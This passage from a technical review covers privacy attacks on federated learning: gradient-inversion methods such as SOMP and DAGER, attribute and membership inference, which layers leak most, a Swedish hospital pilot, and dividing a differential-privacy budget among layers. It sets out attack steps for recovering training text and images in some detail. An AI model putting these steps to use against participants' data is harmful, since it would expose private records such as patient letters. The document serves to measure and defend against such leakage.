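An attacker can also use knowledge of what the data look like. One approach trains an image generator on similar photos and searches only the images it can produce, so every guess is a plausible photo. Another uses the internal statistics of a network trained on public images. According to Valadi and colleagues, the 2022 attack GradViT used such statistics to reconstruct 224-by-224-pixel images from vision transformers, which cut each image into patches and process them with attention layers. GradViT's results suggested that these networks leak more than convolutional ones.

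Such results are difficult to interpret, because a generator trained on chest X-rays will return a convincing chest X-ray whatever the update contains. Valadi and colleagues tried to measure how much of a reconstruction comes from the gradient by giving the attacker a prior of known strength, the true image mixed with a chosen amount of noise. For two networks from the Swin family, adapted to small images, the attack reached an accurate reconstruction from any starting point, including pure noise. For three others, the result was only as good as the starting point. The researchers interpret this as a sign that those three networks' gradients hold too little information, but note that this is not proof. A search that keeps getting stuck near its starting point would produce the same pattern, even if the gradient determined the image completely.

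### Whether it works on a modern image network

Valadi and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct training images from modern, performance-optimised image models, even when the update comes from a single image. They tested conditions that favour the attacker, in which the participant takes one step on one photo, the attacker knows the label, and the network has no dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They used standard networks trained on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, repeated the attacks and searched widely over the attack's settings.

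| Network | Photos in the update | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | almost only noise |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | faint overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | faint overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | almost only noise |

A second photo was enough to protect the most vulnerable network in the group. Three object detectors, which locate and label things in a photo, also resisted reconstruction when participants trained them in the usual way.

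A failed attack is weak evidence on its own, since a better attacker might succeed. The team therefore built a diagnostic test that does not depend on running the attack. It moves in a straight line from random noise to the true image and checks, at regular points, whether a small step towards the true image lowers the gradient distance more than ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors in normal training, a random step did better at 88% to 97% of the points, so the gradient distance gives a search that starts from noise no useful direction. For one detector in inference mode, YOLOv8-nano, random steps never did better, and the full attack recovered faint shapes. The test needs the true image, so it is useful to participants and auditors but not to an attacker.

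The test has two gaps. On small images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T scored as leaky but still resisted the attack, so a bad score does not mean that images will leak. At 224 by 224 pixels, the random steps are too weak to compete and every network gets the same score, including those that resist. The ImageNet results in the table therefore rest only on failed attacks.

In the YOLOv8-nano experiment, a failed attack could have made the model look safe. The distance between gradients changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path from noise to the true image. In single precision, the attack collapsed to a uniform image, but the model leaked once the team switched to double precision.

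Each setting also used a single target image, and the team chose the ImageNet one because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may have made the other networks look less vulnerable. They warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, which use small convolutional networks and low-resolution images, resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. The table is therefore no reassurance for a hospital that trains such a network. Five of the seven team members work at Scaleout Systems, a company that makes federated-learning software, though the team reports these limits openly.

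The USENIX attack by Zhu, Yang and colleagues conflicts with these findings less than it first appears to. They also assume a server that follows the protocol. It sees one randomly chosen round and knows only the model, the error function, and the size and number of the images. But their most striking scores come from CIFAR images, which have 3,072 values each, while a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Valadi and colleagues also found that small images leak. SwinV2-T resisted reconstruction at full resolution, but became fully reconstructable after they changed its first layer to keep the detail of CIFAR images, a change the network needs to train well on them. The two teams would probably agree that a small image can be recovered from a network adapted to it. They disagree about what is typical, and Zhu, Yang and colleagues claim detailed recovery throughout training, on models in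 common use. Anyone applying the two papers to a particular system should check the resolution, the first layer and the mode of the normalisation layers before looking at either paper's average scores.

### Text in large batches

None of the evidence for safety applies to language models, because an attacker can test candidate tokens, as *DAGER* does, instead of gradually refining a guess. *SOMP* turns gradient matching into a similar selection problem, again with a passive server.

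The attack first splits the gradient of the first attention layer among the layer's heads, its parallel parts, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well it fits these per-head gradients. It builds candidate sentences from the best tokens, scoring each next word by its fit with the second layer's gradient and by the sentence's fluency. It then computes the gradient each finished candidate would have produced and picks the candidate whose gradient best aligns with the observed update. It subtracts that candidate's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder, recalculating the weights of all the chosen sentences together after each pick. It stops when it has as many sentences as the batch or when the remainder is close to zero. In tests with parts of the attack removed, this final selection stage mattered most.

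Li and Li compared it with *DAGER* on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The scores are ROUGE-L, which rewards the right words in the right order, with 100 as perfect:

| Reviews in the batch | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| *SOMP* | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

This improvement is expected in theory, because sixteen long reviews can contain more than 4,096 tokens, *DAGER*'s limit on GPT-J, which is set by the model's dimensions. With the smaller GPT-2, the attack took 11 to 22 minutes to process a batch of 16 on a consumer graphics card, depending on how many candidate sentences it kept. Li and Li report that the attack still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 and still works after several local epochs of training.

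The comparison on short sentences is less convincing. With 16 sentences from a film-review dataset, Li and Li report a score of 87.1 for *DAGER* and 92.6 for their own attack. The original *DAGER* experiments reached perfect scores at that batch size, including on LLaMa-2 7B, which has as many dimensions as GPT-J. Li and Li reimplemented *DAGER*, which may explain some of their margin.

The attack relies on three assumptions. The server must receive the participant's update separately, without secure aggregation. The true sentence must survive the first two stages, because the last stage can only choose from the candidates it receives. The attacker must also have a learned prior to score fluency. Valadi and colleagues leave such priors out of their image tests, arguing that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not have one. That argument is weak for text, because the server already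 has a copy of the language model, which is itself a model of what sentences look like.

A larger batch is therefore poor protection for a participant fine-tuning a language model on patient letters, although adding a second photo to the batch stopped the attack on Swin-T. Neither result involves differential privacy. Li and Li tried adding noise, but not together with clipping and a calculated privacy budget.

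### The Swedish pilot

The healthcare providers in the Swedish heart-failure project were Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised them in 2022 in its first regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the authority helps one project interpret the law and publishes its reasoning. Valadi and colleagues say the project was not extended because of the authority's concern about gradient inversion.

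IMY's own report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes different attacks. It accepts that local weights can "remember" personal data and carry it to the central server, but the attacker it considers is the other healthcare provider, which has the finished joint model and its own patient records. The two methods are membership inference and *model inversion*. In model inversion, the attacker starts with an invented patient, changes the values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, and concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data.

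That last inference is doubtful, because a model that has learned its task well will predict a high risk for any sufficiently ill patient, whether or not its training data included a similar one. The providers, who described the attacks to the authority, thought an attempt would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls it "possible, albeit cumbersome".

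If one provider can extract the other's patient data from the shared weights, sharing them legally counts as disclosing that data, which Swedish law generally keeps secret. IMY did not assess whether any exception to secrecy applied, or settle who is legally responsible for the central server, which most research on gradient inversion treats as the attacker. The project had used no real patient data, and IMY stated that its conclusion does not hold for every form of federated training. It listed differential privacy and limits on overtraining among the remedies to explore.

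Evidence about ImageNet photos would not have settled the case, because the model used tables of values such as sex, age and length of stay. The attacks that recover records exactly from tabular updates are more relevant, although the strongest of these needs a malicious server. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data.

They also write that Sweden's regulatory position has since shifted, citing a June 2026 report. *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026) comes from a government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, not from the privacy authority, though one of the authority's security specialists served on the inquiry as an expert. The inquiry concludes that public bodies should use more privacy-enhancing technology, but still need a legal basis whenever they use it to process personal data. Its first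 priority for a shared government service is secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic way to compute on data without revealing it. It proposes a separate assignment to explore differential privacy in health care. On federated training, it still cites the authority's 2023 report.

IMY has recommended that Sweden promote privacy-friendly technology and reduce uncertainty through clearer guidance. This general support for the technology does not withdraw the 2023 assessment.

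## Testing whether layers near the input leak more

Many defences that divide a privacy budget among layers assume that layers near the input leak more, so they add more noise there. If this assumption is wrong for the kind of information an attacker wants, the layers that leak that information get too little noise.

### Reasons to expect it

The first layer takes in the raw record, so dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradients can recover the record. In later layers, the same division recovers only features.

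In text models, the first layer is the embedding table, whose gradient can reveal which words a batch contained. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses this to test whether a given review was in the training data. The attacker lists the words in each batch and decides that the review was included if some batch contains all of its words. On reviews of health-care providers, with 32 reviews in a batch, the test found every review that was in the training data, and 92% of its positive verdicts were right. With 512 reviews in a batch, only 62% were right, because a large batch contains most common words.

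The other reason is that later layers discard detail. LeNet, a small image classifier, reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 400 features before its first fully connected layer (without padding at the edges). If two photos have the same features, an attacker who sees only the features cannot tell them apart. *MAUI* also reports that in ordinary trained models, the classification layers at the end of the network usually leak the features of only a few records in a batch.

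### Why the theorem about processing does not settle it

As the first section explained, the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing data cannot add information, applies to the layers' outputs but not to their gradients, which also contain an error signal passed back from the network's output. Mo and colleagues add that each gradient depends on the weights, which earlier gradients have already changed, so after the first round the weights themselves carry traces of the participant's data.

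Part of the theorem still holds if the participant takes a single gradient step. With the weights and the label fixed, the gradient of layer $l$ depends on the record only through the layer's input, $x_{l-1}$, because the error signal $e_l$ is also computed from $x_{l-1}$. The gradient therefore cannot reveal more about the record than $x_{l-1}$ and the label do, which gives an upper bound on each layer's leakage that falls with depth.

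But a layer can leak far less than its ceiling allows. Suppose the top layer's weights start at zero, as in some training recipes for a newly added output layer. The error signal for the layer below is $\phi'(z) \odot (W^\top e)$, which is zero when $W$ is zero, so the error signals for all lower layers are zero too. In the first step, only the top layer has a non-zero gradient, so only it leaks. The ceiling no longer holds when a participant takes many steps before sending its update, because earlier steps change the lower layers' weights, and later inputs to layer $l$ depend on those changes.

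In large language models, the ceiling may hardly fall with depth, because every layer keeps a vector of thousands of numbers for each token. The attack in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovers input text from a model's internal states. It still worked at layer 24, and it recovered a few inputs in full from layer 32, the last. The attacker had the states themselves, though, so the result shows only that deep layers still hold the text. Those layers' gradients might reveal less.

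The theorem also assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Mo and colleagues give the example of someone trying to judge a reviewer's mood. A sentiment classifier cannot add information to the review, but its output makes the mood easier to extract. They therefore measure *usable information*, which is how much a gradient improves the predictions of the best attack in a given family:

$$\hat I(G_l \to P) = \text{avg}\left[-\ln f(p)\right] - \text{avg}\left[-\ln f(p \mid G_l)\right],$$

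where $f$ is the probability that the attacker assigns to the true answer $p$, first without and then with the gradient of layer $l$. An attacker guessing between two equally likely answers starts at $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. If seeing the gradient lets it assign 90% to the true answer every time, the average falls to 0.11 and the usable information is 0.59. Unlike the quantity in the theorem, this one can rise with depth.

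### Reconstructing images

Mo and colleagues ran matching attacks on small versions of three image networks, LeNet, AlexNet and VGG9, and gave the attacker only some layers' gradients. They used Zhu, Liu and Han's original attack, its variant iDLG, and Geiping and colleagues' attack, which compares gradient directions. They repeated each attack from many random starting images and counted how often the result's similarity to the true image (SSIM) passed a threshold.

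No attack recovered anything meaningful from a single layer, so the experiments used two neighbouring layers at a time. Based on the best result from the three attacks, leakage in LeNet fell steadily with depth for thresholds above 0.5. In AlexNet and VGG9, it peaked in the middle layers. The last pair leaked least in all three networks.

With iDLG alone, which matches gradients by squared distance, leakage generally fell from the first pair to the last. Testing only that attack would therefore have appeared to confirm the assumption. Mo and colleagues suspect that comparing gradient directions picks up differences in the middle layers of deeper networks that squared distance misses. How layers rank by leakage thus depends partly on the attack used to measure it.

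The attacks fail on single layers partly because a layer can have too few parameters to determine the image. LeNet's first convolutional layer has 456 weights and biases, while the image has 3,072 values. In *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count the independent directions in which an update can move when the data change slightly. They prove that if there are fewer such directions than data values, then, under smoothness conditions, other batches arbitrarily close to the true one produce exactly the same update.

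Their theorem is about a whole update, but the argument also applies to one layer's part of it. The gradient of LeNet's first layer, which processes the raw data, therefore cannot determine the image exactly. The gradient of the first fully connected layer cannot either, although it has 48,120 entries, because for one image with a known label, those entries all depend on the same 400 features.

The theorem allows the indistinguishable images to look very alike. LeNet's first two layers together have 2,872 gradient entries, fewer than the number of pixel values, yet they were its leakiest pair. A defender can sometimes rule out exact recovery by counting gradient entries and pixel values, but an attacker may still get a recognisable picture.

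The last layers reveal little about the pixels, but they do reveal the label. With cross-entropy, the usual error function for classification, the error signal for each class is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. Suppose a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is correct. The bias gradient of the last layer is then $(0.2, 0.5, -0.7)$, and the only negative entry marks the diagnosis. In a batch, an entry can be negative only if some record has that label. A patient may care more about the diagnosis than about the scan, so a defence that adds almost no noise to the last layer can expose the more sensitive information.

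### Reconstructing text

Participants who fine-tune a language model sometimes freeze the embedding table, so they send no gradient for it. Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, asked how much an attacker can recover from the remaining layers. They attacked BERT, which has 12 transformer layers and about 109 million parameters, with gradient matching using only chosen parts of the update. A separate language model then helped order the recovered words.

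These are their ROUGE-L scores (100 is perfect) for updates computed from one sentence:

| Gradient used | Share of parameters | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 80.0 | 85.6 | 34.6 |
| All transformer layers | 77.69% | 80.4 | 87.1 | 35.9 |
| First transformer layer | 6.47% | 58.7 | 82.1 | 34.8 |
| Key weights of the first layer | 0.54% | 66.0 | 86.2 | 37.8 |

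CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and the other two datasets contain film reviews. The key weights are one of the tables an attention layer uses to decide which tokens to draw on. On CoLA, layers 6 to 9 were the riskiest, and each alone scored nearly as high as the whole model. A few single components in layers 4, 5, 6 and 8 also scored nearly as high, each with 0.54% of the parameters. On all three datasets, the middle layers leaked more than the first or last ones.

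On every dataset, the search scored better using the gradient of only the first layer's key weights than using the gradient of the whole layer. Discarding part of a gradient cannot add information, so the scores must also depend on how easily the search converges. The advantage of layers 6 to 9 may likewise be partly specific to this search. Each score is an average over only ten batches, so small differences mean little.

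Li and colleagues tested only classification tasks, with batches of one to four sentences that averaged fewer than 25 words. With four CoLA sentences in a batch, the score for the whole gradient fell from 80.0 to 43.8, and the score for the first layer from 58.7 to 38.9. The experiment shows that a short text can leak from almost any part of BERT, but it provides little evidence about long documents in large batches.

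For large batches, the best evidence is *DAGER*, which recovers exact text from the gradients of the first two attention layers by testing every possible token against them. For text, this strongly supports the assumption that layers near the input leak more. But it doesn't show that the other layers need little noise. If a participant protects the first two layers heavily and the rest lightly, *DAGER* fails, but an attacker can still match the gradients of layers 6 to 9.

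### Inferring attributes

Attribute inference does not require the attacker to see any record. In the version by Melis and colleagues, the attacker is another participant, who needs some data of its own, labelled with the property it wants to infer:

1. The attacker isolates the combined update of the other participants, by the same subtraction as in the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues.
2. For each version of the model, it computes the gradients of some batches of its own data that have the property and some that don't.
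3. It trains a classifier, usually a random forest of 50 decision trees, to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. It feeds the other participants' update to the classifier.

The main experiments had two participants, and half of the target's batches contained only photos with the property. Melis and colleagues scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random batch with the property above a random batch without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. While the shared model learned to tell men from women in photos of faces, the attack detected batches of photos of Black people with an AUC of 1.0, even though being Black had almost no correlation with sex in this dataset ($-0.005$). The AUC was also 1.0 for sunglasses, and 0.94 for ordinary glasses.

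The attack could also tell when photos of a particular person entered and left the training data. It became less reliable with more participants. On images, its AUC fell once there were more than about a dozen, but on reviews it still identified many of the authors with 30 participants.

Melis and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the model's internal features to see which layers separate people by properties such as race. In the lower layers, the photos grouped by race, and in the higher layers, by the label the model was learning. This seems to support the assumption that layers near the input leak more, but the maps show features, while participants send gradients.

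Mo and colleagues measured the gradients directly by training random forests on each layer's gradient separately, for many attributes, three image networks and a text classifier. Usable information about the attributes rose through the convolutional layers, peaked at the first fully connected layer and then fell. The pattern was similar in all four networks.

The two results are consistent. The gradient of the first fully connected layer is an error signal multiplied by the output of the last convolutional stage, and that output was still grouped by race in the maps by Melis and colleagues. The attacker therefore sees the grouped features through this gradient.

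In LeNet, the first fully connected layer leaked most even when Mo and colleagues gave the attacker the same number of gradient entries from every layer, or the same fraction of each. The layer's size therefore doesn't fully explain its leakage, although its 48,000 weights give a classifier far more to work with than the 450 in the first convolutional layer. Even 5% of the gradient entries revealed a great deal about the attribute, so sending fewer entries is a weak defence.

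They do not conclude that the early layers hold less information about attributes. An attacker may need more computation to extract it. An attacker who reconstructs a face from the early layers can tell the person's sex from the picture. Protecting attributes therefore requires protecting against reconstruction as well as adding more noise to the layers where a classifier that needs little computation works best.

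Their experiment with noise agrees with their other results. They clipped gradients to a length of 1 and added Gaussian noise to different layers, with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 1. The noise was more effective against reconstruction when added to the first layers, and against attribute inference when added to the last layers. They did not calculate a privacy budget or test the accuracy of the resulting models.

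### Deciding whether a record was in the training data

Training reduces the model's error on the training records, which pushes their gradients towards zero. Records the model has never seen usually have larger gradients. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) bases a membership attack on this difference. The attacker runs a candidate record through the model and computes the gradient for every layer. A second neural network, with a separate part for each layer, combines the gradients, the layers' outputs, the label and the error into one score.

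They tested the layers one at a time on AlexNet, trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The attacker already knew half of the 50,000 training images and used them to train the attack network. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives 50%:

| Layer | Attack using its gradient | Attack using its output |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 75.1% | 74.6% |
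| Second to last | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| Third to last | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Fourth to last | 72.6% | not reported |

The later layers leak more, contrary to the assumption that layers near the input do. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers extract simple features that apply equally well to new images, while the last layers depend most on the particular training images. But the last layer and the fourth to last differ by only 2.5 percentage points, and the comparison leaves out the first two of this AlexNet's six layers.

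Combining the gradients of the last four layers gave 75.15%, hardly more than the last layer alone. The layers leak largely the same information, and this overlap matters more for a defence than their order does. If a defender hides the last layer's gradient, the attacker can use the second-to-last layer's instead and lose only half a percentage point.

In this experiment, the attacker had a finished model and computed the gradients itself. A server in federated training has more information because it sees each participant's updates over many rounds. Against DenseNet, a larger network, Nasr and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 79.2% for an honest-but-curious server and 74.3% for someone who has only the finished model. They don't break down the federated attack's results by layer, so the table is indirect evidence about leakage from updates.

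More recent measurements show a steeper rise with depth, but they measure leakage from a hidden layer's output, called an intermediate representation. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, study a company that returns these outputs to customers who query its model. On a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 without noise, attack accuracy rose from 59.6% at the first convolutional layer to 73.1% at the eighth. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 52.1%, barely better than guessing, to 66.1% at layer 17. With VGG-16 on celebrity photos, it rose from 63.3% to 72.4%. Meng and colleagues use such scores to decide how strongly to protect each layer.

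These figures come from layers' representations, whereas a participant's update exposes the gradient of each layer separately. The output of layer eight depends on the weights of layers one to eight, all of which the training data have shaped. The rise with depth could therefore come from small traces that accumulate from layer to layer, in which case adding noise to layer eight's own update would remove only the trace from that layer.

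The layer-by-layer evidence on large language models also concerns representations. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer's internal states to predict whether a text was in the training data. For Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, the AUC rose steeply in the early layers and peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above the AUC of a classifier that used only surface statistics of the text. The texts from the training data were older than the other texts in this test, so date clues that the surface statistics miss may account for part of the score.

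The signal was much weaker for Tulu3, where the members came from the fine-tuning data. On two sets of chat and instruction data, the AUC reached 0.54 and 0.57 in the middle layers and 0.55 and 0.61 at the second-to-last layer, then dropped at the last. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that layers differ in how much they reveal about membership, and that deeper representations often separate members from non-members better. These figures don't support putting most of the protection near the input, but they also don't establish how a large model's gradients leak.

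### The version that survives

The evidence supports only a narrow form of the assumption that layers near the input leak more. When an honest-but-curious server tries to reconstruct the input, the last layers reveal the least, although they do reveal the label. The first layer is especially risky if it is fully connected or an embedding table. In convolutional networks deeper than LeNet, and in BERT when the attacker matches gradients, the middle layers leaked more than the first.

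Attributes leak most around the first fully connected layer, and membership leaks slightly more towards the output, contrary to the assumption that layers near the input leak more. This is a problem for a defence that uses differential privacy, because its guarantee concerns membership. A rule that adds less noise to deeper layers gives the least protection to those where Nasr and colleagues found the membership signal strongest.

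No rule based on depth is safe against a malicious server, which can insert a leaking layer anywhere in the model, as Nandi, Batista and colleagues (2025) stress in *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes*. In their defense, participants look for layers that contribute little to the model's output but have large gradients, then add noise to those layers or remove them. Their detector caught 91% of the malicious layers and correctly cleared 89% of the harmless ones. The 9% it missed would receive no noise, so participants who rely on the detector still need some protection on every layer.

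### Measuring leakage on one's own model

The results above come mostly from small networks, and the ranking of layers by leakage changed with the network and the attack. Someone who wants to divide a privacy budget by leakage should measure each layer's leakage on the model they intend to train, separately for each kind of information they want to protect.

For reconstruction, Mo and colleagues offer a measure that requires no attack. It tests how much a layer's gradient changes when the input changes slightly. If the gradient hardly moves, many different inputs produce nearly the same gradient, and the attacker will struggle to find the right one. They average this sensitivity over $K$ records:

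$$R_l = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \frac{\partial G_l(x_k)}{\partial x_k} \right\rVert .$$

For the single unit from the earlier examples, with weights $(1, -1, 2)$, a bias of 0.1 and the record $(0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$, changing the record's first value from 0.20 to 0.21 moves the gradient by a distance of about 0.027, or 2.7 times the change in the input. Repeating this calculation for every input value and every layer gives the ranking of layers.

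Which layers appear most sensitive depends on how the size of the change is measured. In the tested networks, these were the first layers when measured by straight-line length, and the layers around the transition from convolutional to fully connected when measured by the sum of absolute changes. Both measures tend to be higher for layers with more weights. It is worth computing both and treating a layer as risky if either is high. Adding noise does not change the derivative, so these measures can help decide where to add noise but cannot test whether there is enough of it.

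To estimate how much each layer leaks about an attribute, the defender can split its own data into records with and without the attribute and compute each group's average gradient for every layer. Mo and colleagues compare the two gradients by the angles $\theta_i$ between the subspaces they span, and use the distance $\sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$ as the layer's risk. These distances largely reproduced the pattern from their attacks. The defender can instead run the attack of Melis and colleagues on one layer at a time, which takes longer but gives a result an outsider can understand, such as an AUC of 0.9 for a patient's sex.

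For membership, Meng and colleagues give a recipe that uses no private data. They take a public dataset similar to the private one, train a *shadow model* with the same architecture on part of it, and keep the rest as non-members. Then they train one attack classifier per layer and use its error rate as the risk score, with fewer errors meaning more leakage. Two changes would make this more suitable for federated training:

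- The classifier should receive each layer's gradient, as in the attack of Nasr and colleagues, because participants send gradients and not representations.
- The defender should calculate the error rate on records that the classifier has not seen. Meng and colleagues calculate it on the classifier's own training set, where a classifier with many inputs can score well by memorising, so a wide layer may look riskier than it is.

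*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) measures leakage with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, instead of with attacks. To save time, it focuses on the layers that most affect the model's predictions, on the grounds that these also carry important private information. The results for attributes and membership make that plausible, but a layer could leak without affecting the predictions much, as happens with the layers that a malicious server inserts.

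The batch size should match the planned training, whichever measure is used. When Mo and colleagues mixed the target's data with ten times as much other data, reconstruction became very difficult. Hiding attributes required 30 to 50 times as much. After the first 10 to 20 passes over the data, the stage of training made little difference, so a measurement early in training should remain useful for some time.

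The defender should also test each layer twice, once with only that layer's gradient visible and once with every gradient visible except that layer's. If the attack does well in both tests, the other layers leak the same information, and extra noise on that layer will do little unless the other layers get more noise too. In Nasr and colleagues' AlexNet, for example, an attacker who couldn't see the last layer could still reach 74.6% with the one before it.

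## Dividing one privacy budget among layers

A defender who has measured how much each layer leaks can add more noise to the layers that leak more and less to the others. For the layers together to have one guarantee with a single ε, their noise levels must satisfy one inequality. The inequality is easy to satisfy, but it ensures the guarantee only under conditions that several published schemes violate.

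### One inequality for all the layers

The *layer-wise Gaussian mechanism* gives every layer its own clipping bound and its own noise level:

1. For each record, clip layer $i$'s part of the gradient to a length of at most $s_i$.
2. Add up the clipped parts over all the records.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ to every entry of layer $i$'s sum.

Tan and colleagues state the condition that the noise levels must meet:

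$$\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \frac{1}{\sigma_*^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_*$ is the noise multiplier for the whole update. If the condition holds, the noisy layers together carry the same guarantee as a single result with sensitivity 1 and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_*$. (If the privacy definition allows replacing a record, $s_i$ in the formula has to be twice the clipping bound.)

The inequality follows from a property of the *Rényi divergence*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any order $\alpha > 1$,

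$$D_\alpha = \frac{\ln\left(\text{avg}_Q\, r^\alpha\right)}{\alpha-1}, \qquad r = P(x)/Q(x),$$

where the average runs over outputs $x$ drawn from $Q$.

Let $P$ be the distribution of the noisy update when a given record is in the data, and $Q$ the distribution when it is not. A small divergence between them means that an observer can hardly tell the two cases apart. For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is $\alpha d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. One record moves layer $i$'s sum by at most $s_i$, so with noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$, layer $i$ contributes at most $\alpha s_i^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$.

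The noise in each layer is independent of the noise in the others, so the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ for the whole update is the product of the layers' ratios. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$D_\alpha \le \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

A single result with sensitivity 1 and noise $\sigma_*$ has a divergence of $\alpha/(2\sigma_*^2)$. Requiring the sum to be at most this value gives the inequality, which holds at every order because $\alpha$ cancels. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) based a privacy definition on the divergence and recommends it for combining mechanisms of different kinds. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, proved the Gaussian formula and the addition rule in a proof assistant, which checked every step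 by computer.

*A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) derives the same inequality without using a divergence. Dividing each layer by its own $\sigma_i$ gives all the noise variance 1, and one record then moves the rescaled update by at most $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2/\sigma_i^2}$. This is one ordinary Gaussian release, so Balle and Wang's exact condition applies. Multiplying each layer by $\sigma_i$ again only processes the output, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

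*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for any set of results with different sensitivities, so the groups need not be layers. A defender could equally well group weights by component, or treat weights and biases separately. *An Improved Private Mechanism for Small Databases* (2015) uses a matrix version of the formula that also allows correlated noise.

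The *budget share* of layer $i$ is the fraction of the total Rényi loss that it uses:

$$p_i = \sigma_*^2\,\frac{s_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma_i = \frac{s_i\,\sigma_*}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

When the defender uses the whole budget, the layers' shares add up to 1. A layer's noise is inversely proportional to the square root of its share, so cutting the share to a quarter only doubles the noise.

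### Three layers, two divisions

For a network with three layers, clipping bounds of 3, 4 and 12, and $\sigma_* = 1$, the inequality requires a variance of $3^2 + 4^2 + 12^2 = 169$ if every layer gets the same noise. If the defender instead wants to protect the input layer and chooses shares of 2%, 38% and 60%, the variances are $9/0.02 = 450$, $16/0.38 \approx 42$ and $144/0.60 = 240$.

| | Input layer | Middle layer | Output layer |
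|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping bound | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| *Equal noise:* variance | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Budget share | 5% | 9% | 85% |
| ε for this layer alone | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| *Chosen shares:* variance | 450 | 42 | 240 |
| Budget share | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| ε for this layer alone | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Both divisions give the whole update an ε of about 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, so the privacy bound against an attacker who can use all three layers is the same. The chosen shares add more noise to the input and output layers and reduce the noise variance in the middle layer to a quarter of its former value.

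Adding equal noise to every layer also divides the privacy budget, though unintentionally. The output layer gets 85% of the budget only because it has the largest clipping bound.

The 4.4 comes from the exact condition. Software that tracks Rényi losses must convert them into an ε, and the result depends on the conversion rule. The simplest rule adds $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ to the loss at order $\alpha$, and the defender picks the order with the smallest total, which is 5.3 here. A sharper rule that is now standard gives 4.7. Sato verified both. All these values are valid upper bounds for the same noise, so two schemes with different reported ε values may be equally private.

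Layer-wise clipping also cuts more from the gradient than the total guarantee requires. With a noise variance of 169 in every layer, the total guarantee holds as long as each record's whole gradient is no longer than 13. A gradient with a length of 5 in the input layer and zero elsewhere already meets this condition, but the input layer's own bound cuts it to 3.

McMahan and colleagues propose *joint clipping*, which avoids some of this loss when the layers have different scales. The participant divides each layer's gradient by a chosen scale, clips the rescaled gradient as a whole, adds noise, and multiplies each layer by its scale again. However, this method doesn't give each layer a fixed share of the budget. With the chosen noise levels from the table, a record whose gradient lies entirely in the input layer could use the whole budget there, raising the ε for that layer alone from 0.5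 to 4.4. A defender who wants a guaranteed limit on one layer therefore has to clip that layer separately.

### Adding up a separate ε for every layer

If each layer has its own ε, the basic composition theorem guarantees that their sum is a valid bound on the total ε, but the bound is loose. In the table, the separate values add up to 6.0 for equal noise and 6.3 for the chosen shares, and δ triples from $10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

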